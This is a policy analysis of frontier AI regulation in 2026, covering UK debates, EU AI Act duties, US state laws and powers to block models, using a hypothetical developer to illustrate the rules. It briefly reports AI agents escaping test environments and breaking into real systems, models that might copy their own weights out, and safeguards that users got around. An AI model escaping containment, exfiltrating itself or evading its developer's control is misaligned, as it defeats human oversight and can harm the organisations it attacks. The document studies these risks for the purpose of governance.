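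Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed books risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also doesn't prevent a model trained abroad from causing harm in Britain, such as by attacking a hospital.

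Two weeks later the minister sounded more worried. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) wrote that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own models. Narayan also announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, more use of frontier AI in the government's cyber defences, and a review of how a bill already before Parliament could protect essential services.

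The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is now the closest thing Britain has to a law on frontier AI. In August the government proposed letting ministers order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable equipment they had already installed. Ministers could do this on national security grounds without publicly naming the supplier (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).

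On 19 October the UK government added a clause about AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to establish how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed regulations and a consultation will follow. Smith (2026) reads it more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that if a power company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models, and penalise it for refusing.

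The clause's reach will depend largely on regulations that ministers have not yet written. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament a few days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### The conditions in late 2026

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and probably understands frontier models better than any other public body in Europe. Its expertise is the strongest reason to think that Britain's existing mitigations are still adequate. But in 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into real systems, and Breese cites reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The institute can discover that a model is dangerous, but it can't make the developer do anything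 about it. An incident response team helps only after an agent has broken in. It is hard to argue that the mitigations of 2024 are still enough to deal with cyberattacks or to contain models during testing, and Narayan comes close to admitting this in a statement. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear.

In 2024, it was reasonable to ask whether anyone had identified a targeted intervention. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, answers that question at length. The committee had opened its inquiry only the month before. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry began with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explaining why they had left over safety, after which the committee questioned current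 staff of four developers.

It found ten gaps in Britain's framework. Five of them are mainly about information:

- officials have no legal right of access to models;
- nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims;
- companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before release;
- they don't have to report incidents;
- whistleblowers have too little protection.

Three more gaps concern control over what companies do. Britain has too few rules on how developers train, contain and internally use unreleased models, no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo. The last two gaps are that Britain has no official definition of acceptable harm and that liability and redress for people harmed by AI are weak.

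The five information gaps are the easiest to turn into targeted rules. A power to halt deployment is much harder to design while the government has not defined acceptable harm. The committee also proposed a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Together these proposals would take several laws, so a government that wants one narrow intervention would have to choose among them.

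The committee agreed with the compliance studies about voluntary measures. It said that cooperation had given the AI Security Institute its influence but did not guarantee that companies would hand over models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute judged a model more dangerous than they did.

Existing legal powers are the most uncertain of the conditions, because Parliament was still changing them at the end of November. The power in the Crime and Policing Act is aimed mainly at illegal content. British hacking law punishes people who knowingly break into a computer, so it is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in without anyone intending it. The cyber bill could fill part of this gap. On Smith's broad reading of the October clause, ministers could use it to demand tests, which would reduce the need for a separate frontier law. But if the clause covers only incidents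 at essential services, it leaves out most of what happens inside a developer before release.

### Would a British law cost Britain access to models?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026. His objection falls under the last of the five conditions, harm to innovation. He argued in a BBC interview that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated alone, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. According to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, dangers from AI would not disappear just because Parliament passed a law.

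The worry about access is reasonable, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and can launch elsewhere first if they find British rules too troublesome. Delay could also make Britain less safe, because the country would get tools for finding software flaws later and so fix those flaws later. Smith points to a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, that researchers discovered in October with OpenAI's tools.

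Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith uses the figures to show that regulation causes delay, but they also show that the delay has been limited. The rate in the EU, which has a binding frontier law, is only four percentage points higher than in Britain, which has none. If developers released 50 models in a year, Britain could expect two more to be delayed or withheld under rules like the EU's.

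Even that may overstate the effect of a frontier law, since the EU's privacy and competition rules also delay products. But a developer gives up much less by skipping Britain, with about 70 million people, than by skipping the EU, with about 450 million. The average also doesn't show which models arrive late, and missing two models that find software flaws might matter much more than missing two translation tools.

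The effect would depend on what the law required. If Britain copied California's duty to publish a safety framework, the largest developers could reuse a document they had already written, and OpenAI seems unlikely to leave the British market over that. Reynolds's warning would be much more convincing if Britain required developers to wait three months for a British test before each launch.

California, a single US state, has passed such a law, so Reynolds's claim that no single country could do so is too strong. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain also has a company to regulate, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A British law couldn't slow down AI development in the rest of the world, but disclosure and incident reporting requirements could work without doing so.

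American officials can cut off Britain's access even if Britain stays friendly with the United States, as they showed when they used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Constantin reports a narrower version of the objection, in which officials fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. At present a developer can show the institute an unfinished model without fear of a fine from its testers. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute proposed making the AI Security Institute an independent technical body and opposed turning it into a regulator.

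The officials' concern is a good argument for having two bodies. In British aviation, one organisation investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, so that people will speak openly to the investigators. But the investigators can also demand evidence by law. If early access depends entirely on goodwill, the institute has to consider before every critical report whether the developer will invite it back. A legal right of access would remove that worry, although a company could still provide the model on time but delay making its best engineers available.

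Reynolds prefers to act with other countries. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the committee wants a global convention on AI safety that year. An international agreement would do more to address competition between companies, but the United States and China would have to sign it, and a government that waits for them before passing its own law may wait a long time. Britain can pass a reporting law while it negotiates a convention.

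Campaigners in the United States drew the opposite conclusion from the same incidents. On September 16, 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They argued that the government, not the companies, should set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, and that independent audits should be compulsory. When transparency is voluntary, they said, companies decide how much to disclose. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

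The summer's incidents support part of this. Companies' own controls failed, and a simple rule requiring an independent check of the network before each hacking test would probably have caught the mistake that connected Anthropic's models to the internet. But the incidents don't show that officials know how to write a good standard for every frontier risk. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so a government would have to borrow from their frameworks even if it made the final decision.

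Narayan and the American campaigners agree that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own models. Britain has so far built up its own testers, while the campaigners want enforceable standards. Reynolds's main objection is weak in the United States, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies and can't avoid a US law on training and testing by launching their models abroad.

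## Duties to assess, disclose and report

The EU, South Korea and three US states have turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. The EU requires developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois mostly require them to publish how they manage those risks and to report serious incidents.

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, earned $10 billion last year and is training a model, L2, with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Larkfield and L2 exceed every revenue and compute threshold in these laws, and Larkfield plans to sell L2 in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

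Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives Larkfield four duties:

- evaluate L2 with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The article doesn't specify how much testing or security is enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code of practice supplies this detail in ten commitments for companies that sign it. A company that doesn't sign still has all four duties and must show the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way.

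### Before release

Larkfield begins with a safety framework. According to the chapter published by the European Commission, Larkfield must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about L2, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The core of the framework is a set of measurable risk tiers. For cyberattacks, Larkfield might place a model in tier 1 if it can exploit known software flaws, in tier 2 if it can take over a weakly defended network, and in tier 3 if it can take over a hardened one. Larkfield must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. At least one tier has to be beyond L2's abilities, so Larkfield must plan for a dangerous ability before it appears.

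Larkfield then works out how L2 could cause each of the code's four named risks, and any others Larkfield has identified, and tests for them. Its testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses to hack shows little about what a criminal could do with it after removing the refusals. They must also bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant criminals could. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless Larkfield searches early and can't find any.

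Larkfield uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It may express the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", instead of numbers, which makes it hard to compare with another company's estimate.

Next, Larkfield decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. Suppose L2 completes 30 of the 32 steps needed to take over a weakly defended network. L2 hasn't quite reached tier 2, but the code requires a safety margin for imperfect tests and for improvements after testing, so Larkfield should probably treat it as a tier 2 model. If the risk is unacceptable, Larkfield must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment.

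Larkfield must have security in place during training. At a minimum, the code requires it to defend against an outside team of roughly ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A foreign intelligence agency could spend much more, but Larkfield has to plan for one only if it expects such an attack. It must also guard against insiders, including L2, which might try to copy its own weights out of the company. The measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption and strict limits on who can reach them.

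Larkfield must give the AI Office a report on L2 by the day of release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check whether the summary is fair. If a company is acting in good faith and submits an interim version first, the AI Office can let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. Larkfield doesn't need officials to approve the report before it starts selling L2.

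### After release

Larkfield must keep monitoring how people use L2. It must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model, and it can't retaliate against those who follow its disclosure rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If L2 is among its most capable models, Larkfield must also update its report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a better model in less than a month.

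When L2 contributes to a serious incident, Larkfield's deadline for the first report depends on the harm. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file.

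Most of this information goes to officials. Larkfield has to publish summaries of its framework and model report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Lighter duties for small companies and familiar models

Small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in their model reports, give oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. These allowances are sensible for a struggling start-up, but the EU's usual definition of a small company fits frontier AI badly. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 250 employees and is under a limit on either turnover or total assets, so a laboratory with 200 staff, no sales and $3 billion in the bank could count as small.

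A more useful concession depends on the model. Suppose Larkfield follows L2 with a cheaper version, L2 Mini. Larkfield can treat L2 Mini as "similarly safe or safer" if the model scores no higher than L2 on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, creates no materially different route to harm, and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The company can then skip the outside evaluations, the six-monthly updates, the public summary and the free access for researchers.

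The comparison model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. Larkfield must also have all the information about it that a full assessment requires, including the weights, so it could use one of its own models but rarely a rival's closed model.

This saves effort where another full assessment would teach officials little. But if L2 turns out to be unsafe, Larkfield has six months to find another reference model for L2 Mini or complete the steps it skipped. That is a long time to leave a model on sale when the main evidence for its safety no longer holds.

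The code also exempts developers from protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

### The three state laws

In the United States, Larkfield must publish the framework itself, though it can remove trade secrets and security details. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, outside testing, protection of weights and the risks of using unreleased models inside the company. Larkfield must also publish a report with each new frontier model, or a system card that contains the same information.

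New York and Illinois copied most of California's requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York frameworks identical. The wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework might therefore be riskier in New York.

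| | EU Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full copy to the AI Office | Public | Public, from 2027 | Public, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No yearly compliance audit, but outsiders test models | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | General EU law; the code encourages non-retaliation | Specific protection | No section in the act | Specific protection |
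| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case the developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definitions of what a company must report matter more than the deadlines. Suppose L2 escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, Larkfield would probably have to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California, New York and Illinois would probably require no report, because New York and Illinois share California's definition, which seems to exclude similar incidents at Anthropic. If L2 is out of control and its attack kills a hospital patient,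 Larkfield must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

The states do get some information about models that never reach customers. Larkfield has to send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are confidential.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in Larkfield, and Larkfield can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and checks whether Larkfield complied with the law's transparency section, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

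Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell officials about a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. Employees in other roles who discover the same danger must rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. In California, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

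New York relies more on an agency. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must pay a share of the office's costs and file a statement with it about their ownership and contacts. Illinois requires a similar filing from January 2027.

In all three states, the civil fines for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to *large* frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but these provisions don't set a fine for failing to do so.

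### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act describes Larkfield's duties in much more general terms. If L2 meets the conditions described earlier, Larkfield must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act doesn't require a public framework or a yearly independent audit.

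The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a company of Larkfield's size, so the act depends on companies wanting to keep good relations with the ministry. In practice, the act is closer to Japan's approach than its binding wording suggests.

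### The case for starting with disclosure

Disclosure is attractive when officials don't yet know which precautions work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's strategy as starting with structured transparency, to build evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If a 2025 rule had required a particular cyber test, every leading model would now pass it.

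Requiring disclosure also costs companies little if they already do much of the work. California's legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, but that some companies' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public. The law requires those companies to do roughly what the more thorough ones were already doing. It also reduces the competitive disadvantage of publishing, since rivals have to publish too.

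The largest change is that a company can now break the law by failing to follow its own framework. If Larkfield's framework commits it to outside testing before every major release, and it skips the testing to release a model before a rival, California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53. Breaking a voluntary commitment would have brought criticism.

Larkfield could avoid this by changing the framework. If the change is material, Larkfield has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, but no official can block the change. The law therefore lets a company weaken a promise only if it does so openly. A $1 million fine is only 0.01% of Larkfield's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more.

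So far, disclosure is least convincing as a source of evidence for later rules. The narrow definition of an incident excludes near-disasters. The public also learns little about the incidents that companies do report, because the reports are exempt from public records laws. California will publish its first anonymized summary in 2027 at the earliest, New York in 2028 and Illinois by the start of 2029. In the meantime, state officials can share the reports with legislators and the federal government, so the evidence may still influence policy, but outside researchers can't check it.

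### Who signed the EU code

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant companies have signed and are implementing the code. Europe could not expect this much uptake from a purely voluntary document. Companies probably signed because it is the easiest way to comply with a binding law. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties under Article 55, but the AI Office has to judge its methods without a common checklist.

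### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Larkfield, 3% would be $300 million. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with the company about how to improve its practices.

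The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, did not move that date. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment tools, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. For 16 months, the EU can enforce duties on a frontier model but not the specific rules meant to protect a job applicant from a biased tool built on it. This weakens the argument that a frontier law can leave discrimination to other rules.

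The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put their number in the dozens.

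The Commission put more pressure on developers in the autumn. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who told them on 11 September to "get their house in order". In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's break-ins. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Under a voluntary system, a government could only have asked again.

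Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins, partly because the Act excludes research models, which might include OpenAI's unreleased prototype. If the exclusion applies, the EU's main law on frontier AI may not cover some of the risks that only a developer can control. The code covers development before release, but it is voluntary, so the AI Office could punish someone only under the Act itself.

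The requests show that the AI Office is willing to act quickly, but asking for documents is the mildest of its powers, and it needs staff who can understand the answers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

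The chairs expected only 5 to 15 companies to be covered. If 15 companies each had two top models and updated each model's report every six months, the office would receive 60 updates a year, plus reports on new models and incidents. A small team could file that many reports, but probably couldn't check the tests behind them.

### The first year of SB 53

California's law has applied since January 2026. Anthropic published a compliance framework for it shortly before then. Incident reports are confidential, so nobody outside government can yet tell how many, if any, the state has received.

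An early dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

Because of SB 53, this argument is about a possible legal violation as well as a company's good faith, which is what supporters of the law wanted. But it depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and can change.

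### What compliance might cost

The state laws don't include estimates of compliance costs, which vary greatly with how much a company already does. A rough calculation for Larkfield, using invented figures, shows which parts matter. Suppose the EU code requires 60 full-time staff at $400,000 each, plus $16 million for computing and outside testers. The total is $40 million a year, or 0.4% of revenue. If Larkfield reuses the work for the American states, three more people could perhaps handle the extra filings for about $1 million.

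Delay could cost Larkfield more than all of this. If L2 would earn $50 million a week and testing held it back for four weeks, the company would lose another $200 million. It can avoid much of that loss by testing during development, which the code encourages with lighter checks at set points.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support suggests that the largest developers don't expect the audits to be ruinous, but it is weak evidence about smaller rivals, which find fixed costs harder to afford.

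### Companies that write their own standards

Critics object that these laws let companies set the standards they are judged by. Larkfield might tighten security once its model can take over a weakly defended network, while a competitor waits until its model can take over a well-defended one. Both could comply with SB 53, although the competitor accepts much more risk.

Defenders reply that companies understand their models best and that a government standard would soon be out of date. This defense is stronger for the EU's rules than for California's, because the EU's code requires a framework to be at least state of the art. A signatory that falls behind its peers may therefore be breaking its commitments, and the AI Office can demand more. California's attorney general can punish a company for omitting a required topic, making a misleading statement or breaking a promise, but has no clear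 power to reject a threshold for being too lax.

The difference fits the heavier burden that the EU places on companies. It also means that letting companies write their own standards is defensible in the states mainly as a temporary arrangement, while legislators compare the frameworks and decide which parts every company should follow. New York can begin that process without a new law, though its office has clearer authority over what companies report than over how safe their models must be.

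### Overlapping laws

A company that sells in many places also has to answer to several governments. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. The law firm Wiley makes a similar complaint about New York in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing the state's 72-hour deadline.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer is unlikely to write a weaker framework for the rest of the country. New York also amended its RAISE Act to align it with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according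 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The reply is convincing for now. Larkfield can write one framework that covers the ten topics in detail and apply the shortest deadline to every incident. Filing the same short description with three state offices is a nuisance, but it takes hours rather than months.

The burden would grow if New York used its rulemaking power to demand different information, or if 20 more states passed laws with their own definitions. As a partial remedy, California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. Illinois can accept one for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. Congress has not passed a law that would qualify.

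## Powers to delay or block a model

California, New York and Illinois can fine Larkfield for a missing document, but their frontier laws don't let an official stop it from releasing L2. A law that grants such a power has to settle six questions:

- Who decides: an agency, a minister, a judge or someone else?
- What evidence do they need?
- How dangerous must the model be?
- Who has the burden of proof, and how strong must the proof be?
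- How long does an order last?
- Who can overturn it, and how quickly?

The level of danger required to delay or block a model gets the most attention, but the evidence required and the speed of court review can matter just as much. If an official may act only against a threat to a million lives but needs no evidence of one, the limit does not restrain the official. A court that takes a year to overturn a bad order is little help to a company whose model will be out of date in six months.

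### How Washington stopped two models without a new law

Executive Order 14409, the order on early government access described earlier, gives officials no power to delay or block a model. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the order's reviews are voluntary.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to hold back two models anyway. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs a licence to export a particular item. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. The United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Anthropic withdrew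 both models on June 12 and restored them on July 1.

American export rules can count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An export licence requirement can therefore affect domestic sales, because a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

With OpenAI, a request was enough. The company limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

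Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description is reasonable, because a developer that has watched the Commerce Department shut off a rival's models by letter has good reason to treat a request as an instruction and to consult officials before releasing anything, much as companies do under a licensing law. Unlike under a licensing law, though, a developer can decline the June review and launch without government approval. Doing so would be risky, but nobody knows how risky, because two cases in one summer are too few to show how often officials would act.

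The stronger objection is that the Commerce Department decided alone and without written rules. It acted on evidence of weak safeguards, but published no standard for how weak safeguards must be, or how much harm must be possible, to justify a restriction. The burden of proof was effectively on Anthropic, since a company that needs a licence has to satisfy the officials who grant it. The restriction had no expiry date, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from court challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act.

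The government has said just as little about the voluntary reviews. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) describes a lawsuit over how little agencies have revealed about their testing, and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. It is reasonable to keep a model's weaknesses secret, because publishing them would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the standard a model has to meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone.

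### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly gives the European Commission the power to request that a developer restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

The article sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The text requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, but the EU's proportionality test narrows this discretion considerably. Taking L2 off the market would burden Larkfield much more than adding a filter to the model, so the Commission would have to explain why a filter wasn't enough.

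Larkfield would normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acted, though the Commission can move faster in an emergency. The AI Office can also open a dialogue with Larkfield first and make any promises the company offers binding. If that fails, Larkfield can sue in the EU's General Court. The withdrawal would stay in force, with no fixed end date, unless Larkfield persuaded the judges to suspend it.

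The main limit on the EU's power is that it covers only supply to the European market. If L2 escapes from a test in California before Larkfield has offered it to anyone, there is no model on the European market to withdraw.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

No U.S. federal law yet gives officials a comparable power over frontier models, but several bills would. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), sets out the most detailed procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

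The bill uses California's casualty and damage figures, but it also counts help with a "cyber weapon". It could therefore cover a case in which a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on hospitals, which California's definition probably doesn't cover.

The bill also defines "imminent" more loosely than its ordinary meaning. An imminent catastrophic risk is a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the harm will happen. On a literal reading, the secretary only has to show that the risk exists now, even if the disaster may be years away. A court might well require something closer to the ordinary meaning.

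An order would come in two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. Larkfield would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep L2 off the market longer, the secretary has to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

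At the hearing, the government has the light burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. Larkfield can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Since L2 earns $50 million a week, Larkfield could lose about $320 million before a judge considered whether the order was reasonable. Disobeying could cost more, because the fine is up to $10 million a day and L2 earns about $7 million a day. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

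Under the evidence rules, the secretary must apply any testing methods the department has published, and include the results, before making a full finding. If the department has published none, the secretary doesn't have to produce a technical assessment. This gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason never to publish a method.

The bill also restrains the government more than current law does, by making emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over any other attempt to restrict a model on that ground. This might have stopped the June letter to Anthropic, but a determined administration could instead cite concerns about foreign access to the technology, and the company would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

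The early draft of the bill, which Roll Call reported in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, and *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. By early December, Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that this version still includes a power to block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

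### Four other American proposals

A confidential draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would let a federal judge in Washington decide whether to stop a model's release. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test each company and its frontier models. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, and the department would then present its evidence to the judge. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and reach roughly California's thresholds for deaths or damage.

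Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* points out that the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency that could stop a model. Anthropic, which lost two models to an export-control letter in June, would gain from such a rule. That doesn't make the rule a bad idea, because it would also protect every other developer, and the public if a future government tried to use safety as a pretext.

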